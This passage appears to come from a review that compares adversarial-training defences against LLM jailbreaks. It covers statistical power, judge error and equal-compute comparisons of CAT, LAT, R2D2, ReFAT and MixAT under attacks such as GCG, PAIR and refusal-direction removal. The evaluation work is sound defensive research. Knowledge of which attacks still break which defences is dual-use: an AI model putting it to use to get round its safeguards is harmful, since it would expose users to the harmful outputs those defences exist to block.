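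With $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, the Wilson interval for 2 successes in 40 runs from 1.4 to 16.5 percent (own arithmetic). The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, runs from −1.8 to 11.8 percent, but a rate can't be negative. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, uses the Wilson interval because the simpler one works poorly near 0 and 1.

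If one model loses 2 of 40 prompts, another must lose at least 9 before an exact test finds a significant difference at the 5 percent level (own arithmetic). To tell true rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{\Bigl(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Bigr)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. With $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$, the test finds a real difference 80 percent of the time. Separating 5 from 10 percent then takes about 435 prompts per model (own arithmetic), slightly more than the 400 in the whole of HarmBench.

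Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models differ. If $b$ prompts break only the first model and $c$ break only the second, the statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$. When every prompt that breaks the better model also breaks the worse one, about 155 prompts are enough to distinguish a 5 percent failure rate from a 10 percent one. When the failures are unrelated, the number stays near 435 (own arithmetic). Models trained from the same checkpoint probably share many failures, so the paired test should need fewer prompts.

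Measuring full budget curves requires even more prompts. Comparing two methods at five budgets under four attacks gives 20 comparisons, and at least one is likely to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, an unpaired test of rates of 5 and 10 percent needs about 830 prompts (own arithmetic). *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents, applied this correction to 18 planned comparisons. With about 252 trials per condition, it could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 points.

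Very robust models need even larger tests. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), 400 prompts have a 19 percent chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, and a reliable test takes about 4,670 prompts per model. Showing that a model's harm rate is below a set limit takes fewer prompts than showing that it is lower than another model's.

Rerunning an attack on the same prompts doesn't replace testing it on new ones. *Risk Under Pressure* reports GCG's success rate on Tulu 3 after RLVR as 54 percent, plus or minus 1 point, over ten seeds. With 200 behaviours, the margin for new requests of the same kind is about 7 points (own calculation). The published margin mostly measures how much the result changes between runs of the attack.

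Compute limits the sample size. Testing one model on 435 prompts with standard GCG takes about 200 times as many passes as the whole CAPO run (own arithmetic). A practical plan is to run the templates, the plain repeated requests and the harmless requests on the full sets, and GCG on a smaller fixed subset, chosen before training and used for every model. Evaluators can then claim only GCG differences large enough to detect with that subset.

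More prompts can't correct a judge that makes different errors on different models. If the judge correctly flags a fraction TPR of harmful replies and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of harmless ones, Chouldechova and colleagues show that a true success rate $\alpha$ appears on average as

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, a judge with 80 percent accuracy on each of two models gives success rates of 46 and 60 percent when both true rates are 50. If both true rates were 5 percent, the same error rates would give 19 and 33 percent (own arithmetic), because most of the flagged replies would be false alarms. Adversarially trained models are at risk of such false alarms because some attacks make them produce broken text. Xhonneux and colleagues checked one attack by hand because the replies were sometimes strange enough to confuse their classifier. Evaluators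 should therefore check a sample of replies from each trained model by hand and correct each success rate using the judge's error rates on that model. Results also vary between training seeds, and testing a single trained model cannot measure that variation.

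## What the published comparisons show when read at equal budget

None of the main papers that directly compare these methods trains several of them on one model and one dataset at several equal budgets. Readers can still draw some conclusions about equal budgets from which method had more compute. If the method with less compute wins, its lead would usually hold at an equal budget, because the ranking would change only if the losing method became more robust with less training. If the method with more compute wins, the extra compute alone might explain the result. This reasoning is more reliable for robustness than for usefulness, since a model trained for less time may refuse fewer harmless requests. Differences in starting models, prompts and tests can favour either method, so readers have to weigh them separately.

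### CAT and CAPO against R2D2

Xhonneux and colleagues base their claim to beat R2D2 on a comparison of two models that are both named Zephyr. CAT started from the finished Zephyr chat model and trained adapters, while R2D2 started from Mistral 7B, the base model from which other developers had built Zephyr, and used far more compute. The *MixAT* group later ran its own attacks on both released models. The table gives the results as percentages of 40 requests. The long-prompt attack puts 64 examples of compliance before the harmful request.

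| Model | Tested by | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Long prompt | Harmless commands answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, before training | Xhonneux and colleagues | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100 |
| CAT | Xhonneux and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99 |
| R2D2 | Xhonneux and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Zephyr, before training | *MixAT* | 85 | 90 | 97.5 | Not reported | 100 |
| CAT | *MixAT* | 5 | 2.5 | 42.5 | Not reported | 97.5 |
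| R2D2 | *MixAT* | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Not reported | 30 |

In Xhonneux and colleagues' test, CAT was clearly more robust to PAIR than R2D2 was, even if PAIR's success rate against R2D2 was 40 percent, the figure in their text, rather than the 60 percent in their table. The MixAT group's test reversed the ranking, with PAIR breaking R2D2 on three requests and CAT on 17.

PAIR gives unstable measurements because a language model writes its attacks with some randomness. MixAT reports three PAIR runs against the same CAT model, which succeeded on 42.5, 17.5 and 5 percent of requests. Results also depend on the choice of requests. On 40 harmful requests from XSTest, PAIR succeeded 87.5 percent of the time against R2D2 and never against CAT.

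Other attacks in the MixAT group's test also give mixed results on which model is more robust. TAP, which resembles PAIR but explores several lines of rewriting at once, succeeded more often against CAT (42.5 percent, compared with 15 percent for R2D2). PAP, which paraphrases requests using persuasion techniques, succeeded more often against R2D2 (65 percent, compared with 40 percent for CAT), as did handwritten jailbreaks (45 percent, compared with 5 percent). At least one attack succeeded on 70 percent of requests against CAT and 77.5 percent against R2D2, a difference of three requests.

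Yu and colleagues applied CAT and R2D2 to the same chat models, using the same file of prompts. On Mistral 7B, CAT did better against GCG, which succeeded 19.9 percent of the time versus 22.7 percent for R2D2, but R2D2 did better against PAIR (39.5 percent versus 45.7). On Llama 3 8B, CAT did better against GCG (11.8 percent versus 22.5) and slightly better against PAIR (16.1 versus 19.4). R2D2 ran out of memory and became unstable on Gemma 7B, so there is no result for it on that model.

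Overall, CAT is about as robust as R2D2 and uses much less compute. Whether it is more robust depends on the attack and the tester. The evidence on usefulness is more consistent. Both groups who tested the Zephyr models found that CAT answers nearly all harmless commands, while R2D2 refuses more than half. The gap is smaller on XSTest's harmless requests, of which CAT answered 50.8 percent and R2D2 33.6 percent.

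The evidence for CAPO against R2D2 is weaker because the two methods were trained from different starting models. Xhonneux and colleagues trained CAPO only on Gemma 2B and Phi-3, and report higher average robustness than R2D2's. But Phi-3 was already much harder to break than Zephyr, R2D2's starting model. Before any adversarial training, GCG succeeded on 25 percent of requests against Phi-3 and 75 percent against Zephyr. The figure of 299 times less compute is for CAPO, but the Zephyr result reported with it is for CAT.

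Neither CAT nor CAPO is clearly better. On Phi-3, only CAPO reduced PAIR's success rate. On Gemma, GCG broke the CAPO model on seven of 40 requests and the CAT model on two, while PAIR broke the CAPO model on five and the CAT model on six. CAPO's advantage is therefore limited to PAIR on Phi-3, where CAPO had more compute.

### LAT against R2D2, embedding attacks and refusal training

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided unequal starting models by training Llama 2 7B chat in four ways, with three random seeds for each. Embedding attacks and the full method with LAT each took 9 times as many passes as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many.

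The two runs at 9 passes are the only pair of methods in these papers matched on compute, and their data match too. Perturbing the latent layers adds no passes because a single backward pass yields the gradients for the embeddings and all four attacked layers. Of the four methods, the full method had the best average robustness, and it scored higher than embedding attacks alone on two of the three measures of usefulness. This supports the claim that latent perturbations add robustness at no extra compute, at least on Llama 2. However, the full method had more to tune, since each attacked layer has its own bound.

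Later tests by other groups don't settle whether the advantage holds elsewhere. On Llama 3, Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between the released LAT model and their own CAT model when they averaged results across four attacks. They didn't retrain LAT, so the two models were trained on different data.

LAT also matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with far less compute. R2D2 would win at an equal budget only if it improved with less compute, which is unlikely for robustness. On usefulness, the starting Llama 2 model answered 97.6 percent of harmless requests, compared with 93.6 percent after refusal training, 93.8 after R2D2, 94.4 after training with embedding attacks and 96.2 after the full method. The standard errors run from 1.6 to 3.5 points, so the differences between the trained models could be chance.

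In the comparison with refusal training, LAT instead had the larger budget, with nine times the compute. Sheshadri and colleagues did not give refusal training a matching budget on either model. On Llama 3 8B they tested only refusal training and the full method, again with three seeds each. In the next table, AutoPrompt is an older token search, and the last attack combines GCG with many examples of compliance.

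| Measure (percent) | Starting model | Refusal training, 1× | Full method, 9× |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| MT-Bench, single turn | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Plain harmful requests, ASR | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR, ASR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling, ASR | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt, ASR | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GCG, ASR | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
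| GCG with many examples, ASR | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

The full method was at least as robust against every attack, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The gap between the two methods is nearly eight times its standard error under PAIR but 2.5 to 3.7 times under the other four jailbreaks (own arithmetic), which is weak evidence with three seeds. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their judge's labels by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the replies labeled as successful attacks were false positives. Success rates of 1 and 4 percent may therefore consist largely of errors, although the trends were similar overall with a second judge.

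With nine times the compute, refusal training could use many more prompts or repetitions. More of the same training would probably not close the gap under PAIR, since PAIR succeeded more often against the refusal-trained model than against the starting model. It might close the smaller gaps under GCG and prefilling, where refusal training had already removed most of the failures. Refusal training kept the model's MMLU score intact, while the full method lowered it by 2.5 points.

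### ReFAT against the other methods

ReFAT comes closest to refusal training in compute. Yu and colleagues count 2.5 passes per example for ReFAT, compared with 2 for refusal training, 22 for CAT and LAT, and 2,572 for R2D2. They describe ReFAT as needing 1,700 times less compute than R2D2, but dividing the two counts gives a ratio of about 1,030.

The next table averages the success rates of GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten jailbreaks on 400 requests. I calculated these averages from the published scores. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless requests that each model answered, in the order Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma.

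| Method | Llama 3 8B, average ASR | Mistral 7B, average ASR | Gemma 7B, average ASR | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.6 | 70.9 | 34.8 | 97.2 / 92.4 / 89.2 |
| Refusal training | 16.5 | 41.6 | 26.5 | 96.4 / 88.4 / 88.4 |
| R2D2 | 12.4 | 27.2 | No result | 90.2 / 80.0 / no result |
| CAT | 9.2 | 27.0 | 12.0 | 96.6 / 83.6 / 87.9 |
| LAT, released model | 9.0 | Not tested | Not tested | 98.0 / not tested |
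| ReFAT | 7.8 | 18.4 | 9.2 | 97.6 / 88.4 / 88.7 |

ReFAT's lead over refusal training is close to an equal-budget result. Both methods used the same data, and ReFAT's extra quarter of passes can't plausibly explain a drop from 41.6 to 18.4 percent on Mistral. But Yu and colleagues didn't test refusal training with an away loss, which might have narrowed the gap. With no attack, ReFAT's Llama 3 model complied with 7.6 percent of harmful requests, compared with 4.9 percent for the refusal-trained model.

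ReFAT also beat CAT and R2D2 with far less compute, which strengthens the claim. But Yu and colleagues tuned only ReFAT, trying four rates of removing the refusal direction and four sets of layers, and kept the published settings for CAT and R2D2. They also trained only one model per method and setting. ReFAT's lead over CAT is 8.7 points on Mistral, which is hard to attribute to chance, but only 2.8 on Gemma and 1.4 on Llama 3.

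The table leaves out a fifth attack, which removes the refusal direction from the model's activations. ReFAT trains against this attack, so including it favours ReFAT, just as including GCG favours R2D2. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded 10.4 percent of the time against ReFAT and 36.5 percent against CAT. Including it would raise ReFAT's average lead over CAT on that model from 1.4 points to 6.3 (own arithmetic). The attack requires access to the model's internals, so it matters for models with public weights but not for those behind an API.

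The comparison between ReFAT and LAT is mixed. GCG succeeded more often against ReFAT (13.3 percent, versus 9.1 for LAT), while PAIR succeeded much more often against LAT (20.7 percent, versus 11.5 for ReFAT). Sheshadri and colleagues had reported much lower averages for LAT, 0.9 and 3.3 percent, than these scores for the released model. *MixAT* also tested the released model and measured 0 and 20 percent.

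Usefulness scores differ just as much between groups. The released LAT model answered 98 percent of XSTest's harmless requests in Yu and colleagues' test and 63.6 percent in the MixAT group's. Yu and colleagues scored 100 of the requests with three judge models, and the MixAT group checked all 250 for refusals, so the scoring probably accounts for most of the gap. Comparing published scores from different papers is therefore not a sound way to rank methods.

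### MixAT against CAT, LAT and R2D2

*MixAT* compares its method, which runs CAT's embedding attack on both plain and paraphrased prompts, with other methods on four models. The table covers the two smaller models. "Any attack" is the share of 40 requests on which at least one of the paper's attacks succeeded, counting the plain request as an attack. I calculated GPU-hours from the published training times.

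| Starting model and method | GPU-hours | Any attack | GCG | PAIR | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, R2D2, released | 128 (A100) | 77.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 33.6 |
| Zephyr, CAT, retrained | 13.3 (A100) | 67.5 | 12.5 | 55 | 50.0 |
| Zephyr, CAT on MixAT's schedule | About 5.3 (A100) | 75 | 12.5 | 25 | 45.6 |
| Zephyr, LAT, retrained | 1.7 (H200) | 97.5 | 45 | 85 | 93.2 |
| Zephyr, paraphrases only | 5.7 (A100) | 77.5 | 55 | 15 | 94.0 |
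| Zephyr, MixAT | 8.0 (A100) or 2.1 (H200) | 15 | 12.5 | 0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3, CAT, retrained | 21.5 (A100) | 82.5 | 7.5 | 70 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3, LAT, released | Not reported | 40 | 0 | 20 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3, LAT, retrained | 1.4 (H200) | 67.5 | 17.5 | 37.5 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3, MixAT | 14.5 (A100) or 1.7 (H200) | 25 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 40.0 |

MixAT's lead over CAT on Zephyr very probably holds at equal compute, although nobody has run the exact test, which would be an eight-hour CAT run. One CAT run used more GPU time than MixAT and another used less. On most requests, at least one attack broke each CAT model, and the longer run improved CAT's score by only three requests. No other language model comparison in these papers comes as close to a budget curve.

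MixAT's lead over CAT held in every check the group made for randomness. Attacking the same MixAT model three times gave "any attack" rates of 12.5, 17.5 and 15 percent, while the CAT model's rates were 70, 40 and 55 percent. Three MixAT models trained with different seeds all scored 12.5 percent. On 240 requests, with GCG left out because it takes too long, the rates were 6.7 percent for MixAT and 56.2 percent for CAT. The group also warns that results vary most between tests for moderately robust models such as CAT.

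Usefulness varied more. The three MixAT models, trained with identical settings but different seeds, answered 88.4, 74 and 62.8 percent of XSTest's harmless requests. A gap of 20 points between two methods on that test could therefore come from the seed. To compare the methods at similar usefulness, the group multiplied the trained adapters by factors from 0 to 1.5, which weakens or strengthens the effect of the training. As the factor rose, MixAT's attack success rates fell faster than CAT's, while its usefulness stayed similar or higher. When the group trained and tested without storing the weights in 4 bits, the "any attack" rate rose to 90 percent for CAT and 22.5 percent for MixAT.

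The data are only partly equal. The test suite includes PAP, the paraphrasing attack that MixAT trains on, so part of MixAT's lead was expected. But MixAT also did better than CAT against TAP and PAIR, which were not used in its training. Paraphrases alone don't explain the result, since training only on them left the "any attack" rate at 77.5 percent. The MixAT paper also tests alternating between paraphrased batches and embedding attacks. Across nine mixing ratios from 10 to 90 percent paraphrases, the "any attack" rate averaged 37.8 percent, compared with 13.9 percent when the embedding attack was applied on top of the paraphrases (own arithmetic). The alternating version uses less compute per step because some of its batches get no embedding attack, so an equal-compute comparison would also need an alternating run with more steps.

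The case against LAT is less clear. On Zephyr, LAT and MixAT took similar GPU time on the same H200, and LAT did far worse, but the group had struggled to tune it there. A second LAT version with a different benign loss cut the "any attack" rate to 52.5 percent but reduced the MMLU score from 56.2 to 22.9. On Llama 3, the released LAT model did worse than MixAT by six of 40 requests, which could be chance, and the group calls the two models' robustness comparable.

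That LAT model was also more useful, answering all 40 of the harmless commands that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote, while MixAT answered 85 percent and CAT 65 percent. If a developer required at least 95 percent, the released LAT model would be the most robust Llama 3 model left.

MixAT outperforms R2D2 by a large margin except under GCG, the attack R2D2 trains on. R2D2 used 16 times as many GPU-hours (own calculation), so MixAT's better results can't be due to more compute. The starting models differ in the same way as in the comparison with CAT.

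### LAT, R2D2 and a cheaper method on classifiers

He and colleagues trained every method from the same classifier, so their results give a cleaner comparison of LAT and R2D2 than the chat models do. The table shows their results on classifying film reviews, with success rates and accuracy in percent. The random-token attack tries appending different random strings until one works.

| Model | Method | GCG | Random tokens | Accuracy without attack | Trillion FLOPs per step |
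|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | R2D2 | 58 | 8 | 100 | 3,750 |
| | LAT | 2 | 0 | 95 | 167 |
| | CAT | 8 | 1 | 98 | 185 |
| | Their cheaper method | 15 | 5 | 98 | 140 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | R2D2 | 35 | 7 | 96 | 331 |
| | LAT | 10 | 6 | 95 | 66 |
| | CAT | 35 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| | Their cheaper method | 26 | 38 | 98 | 39 |
| Pythia 1.4B | R2D2 | 19 | 5 | 100 | 162 |
| | LAT | 14 | 1 | 96 | 29 |
| | CAT | 19 | 4 | 98 | 32 |
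| | Their cheaper method | 33 | 14 | 94 | 20 |

LAT beat R2D2 under GCG on all three models and used less compute per step. On Llama and Qwen the gaps are far larger than chance would produce in 100 test examples, but on Pythia the gap is five examples. R2D2 trains on GCG attacks, so losing under GCG counts against it more than losing under PAIR would. He et al. shortened R2D2's training schedule on every model and note that more rounds might improve it. The evidence therefore favours LAT on classifiers, but the per-step figures don't show how much compute the complete runs used.

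LAT also did better than CAT under GCG while using fewer FLOPs. The difference is clear only on Qwen, where GCG succeeded 10 percent of the time against LAT and 35 percent against CAT. LAT trained all the weights while CAT trained only adapters, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of attacking a hidden layer.

Their lower-compute method, which uses the pruned copy, had a GCG success rate 13 to 19 points higher than LAT's. He and colleagues still argue that it offers a good trade between robustness and compute. At equal budget, LAT would get about four inner steps on Pythia instead of eight (own calculation), and it may well remain more robust. The lower-compute method's memory advantage is better established, because giving LAT fewer inner steps wouldn't reduce its peak memory.

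### Verdicts

In the table, "less" and "more" describe the compute of the method that the claim favours.

| Claim | Compute-matched? | Data-matched? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT is more robust than R2D2 (Xhonneux and colleagues) | No, less | No; different starting models | CAT is about as robust and more useful. A lead in robustness depends on the attack and the tester. |
| CAPO is more robust than R2D2 (Xhonneux and colleagues) | No, less | No; no starting model in common | Untested |
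| LAT matches or beats R2D2 (Sheshadri and colleagues) | No, less | Largely; same starting model | Holds on Llama 2 |
| Latent perturbations improve on embedding attacks alone (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Yes, in passes | Yes | Holds on average on Llama 2 |
| LAT is more robust than refusal training (Sheshadri and colleagues) | No, nine times more | Yes | Likely under PAIR; open under other attacks |
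| ReFAT is more robust than refusal training (Yu and colleagues) | Nearly, a quarter more passes | Yes | Holds against training that only teaches refusals |
| ReFAT is more robust than CAT and R2D2 (Yu and colleagues) | No, less | Same file of prompts, different target answers | Holds on Mistral. The lead over CAT is small on Gemma and Llama 3. |
| ReFAT is more robust than LAT (Yu and colleagues) | No, less | No; LAT not retrained | Mixed; depends on the attack |
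| MixAT is more robust than CAT (*MixAT*) | Nearly; CAT lost with more GPU time and with less | Partly; MixAT adds paraphrases | Holds on Zephyr and probably on the larger models |
| MixAT is more robust than LAT (*MixAT*) | Roughly, on the same GPU | Not shown | Holds for the retrained LAT models. The released Llama 3 model is comparable and more useful. |
| MixAT is more robust than R2D2 (*MixAT*) | No, less | No; different starting models | Holds, except under GCG |
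| LAT beats R2D2 under GCG on classifiers (He and colleagues) | No, less per step | Yes; same task and starting model | Holds on Llama and Qwen, and is unclear on Pythia |
| The cheaper method trades robustness for compute well (He and colleagues) | No, less | Yes; same task and starting model | Open until someone tests LAT with fewer attack steps |
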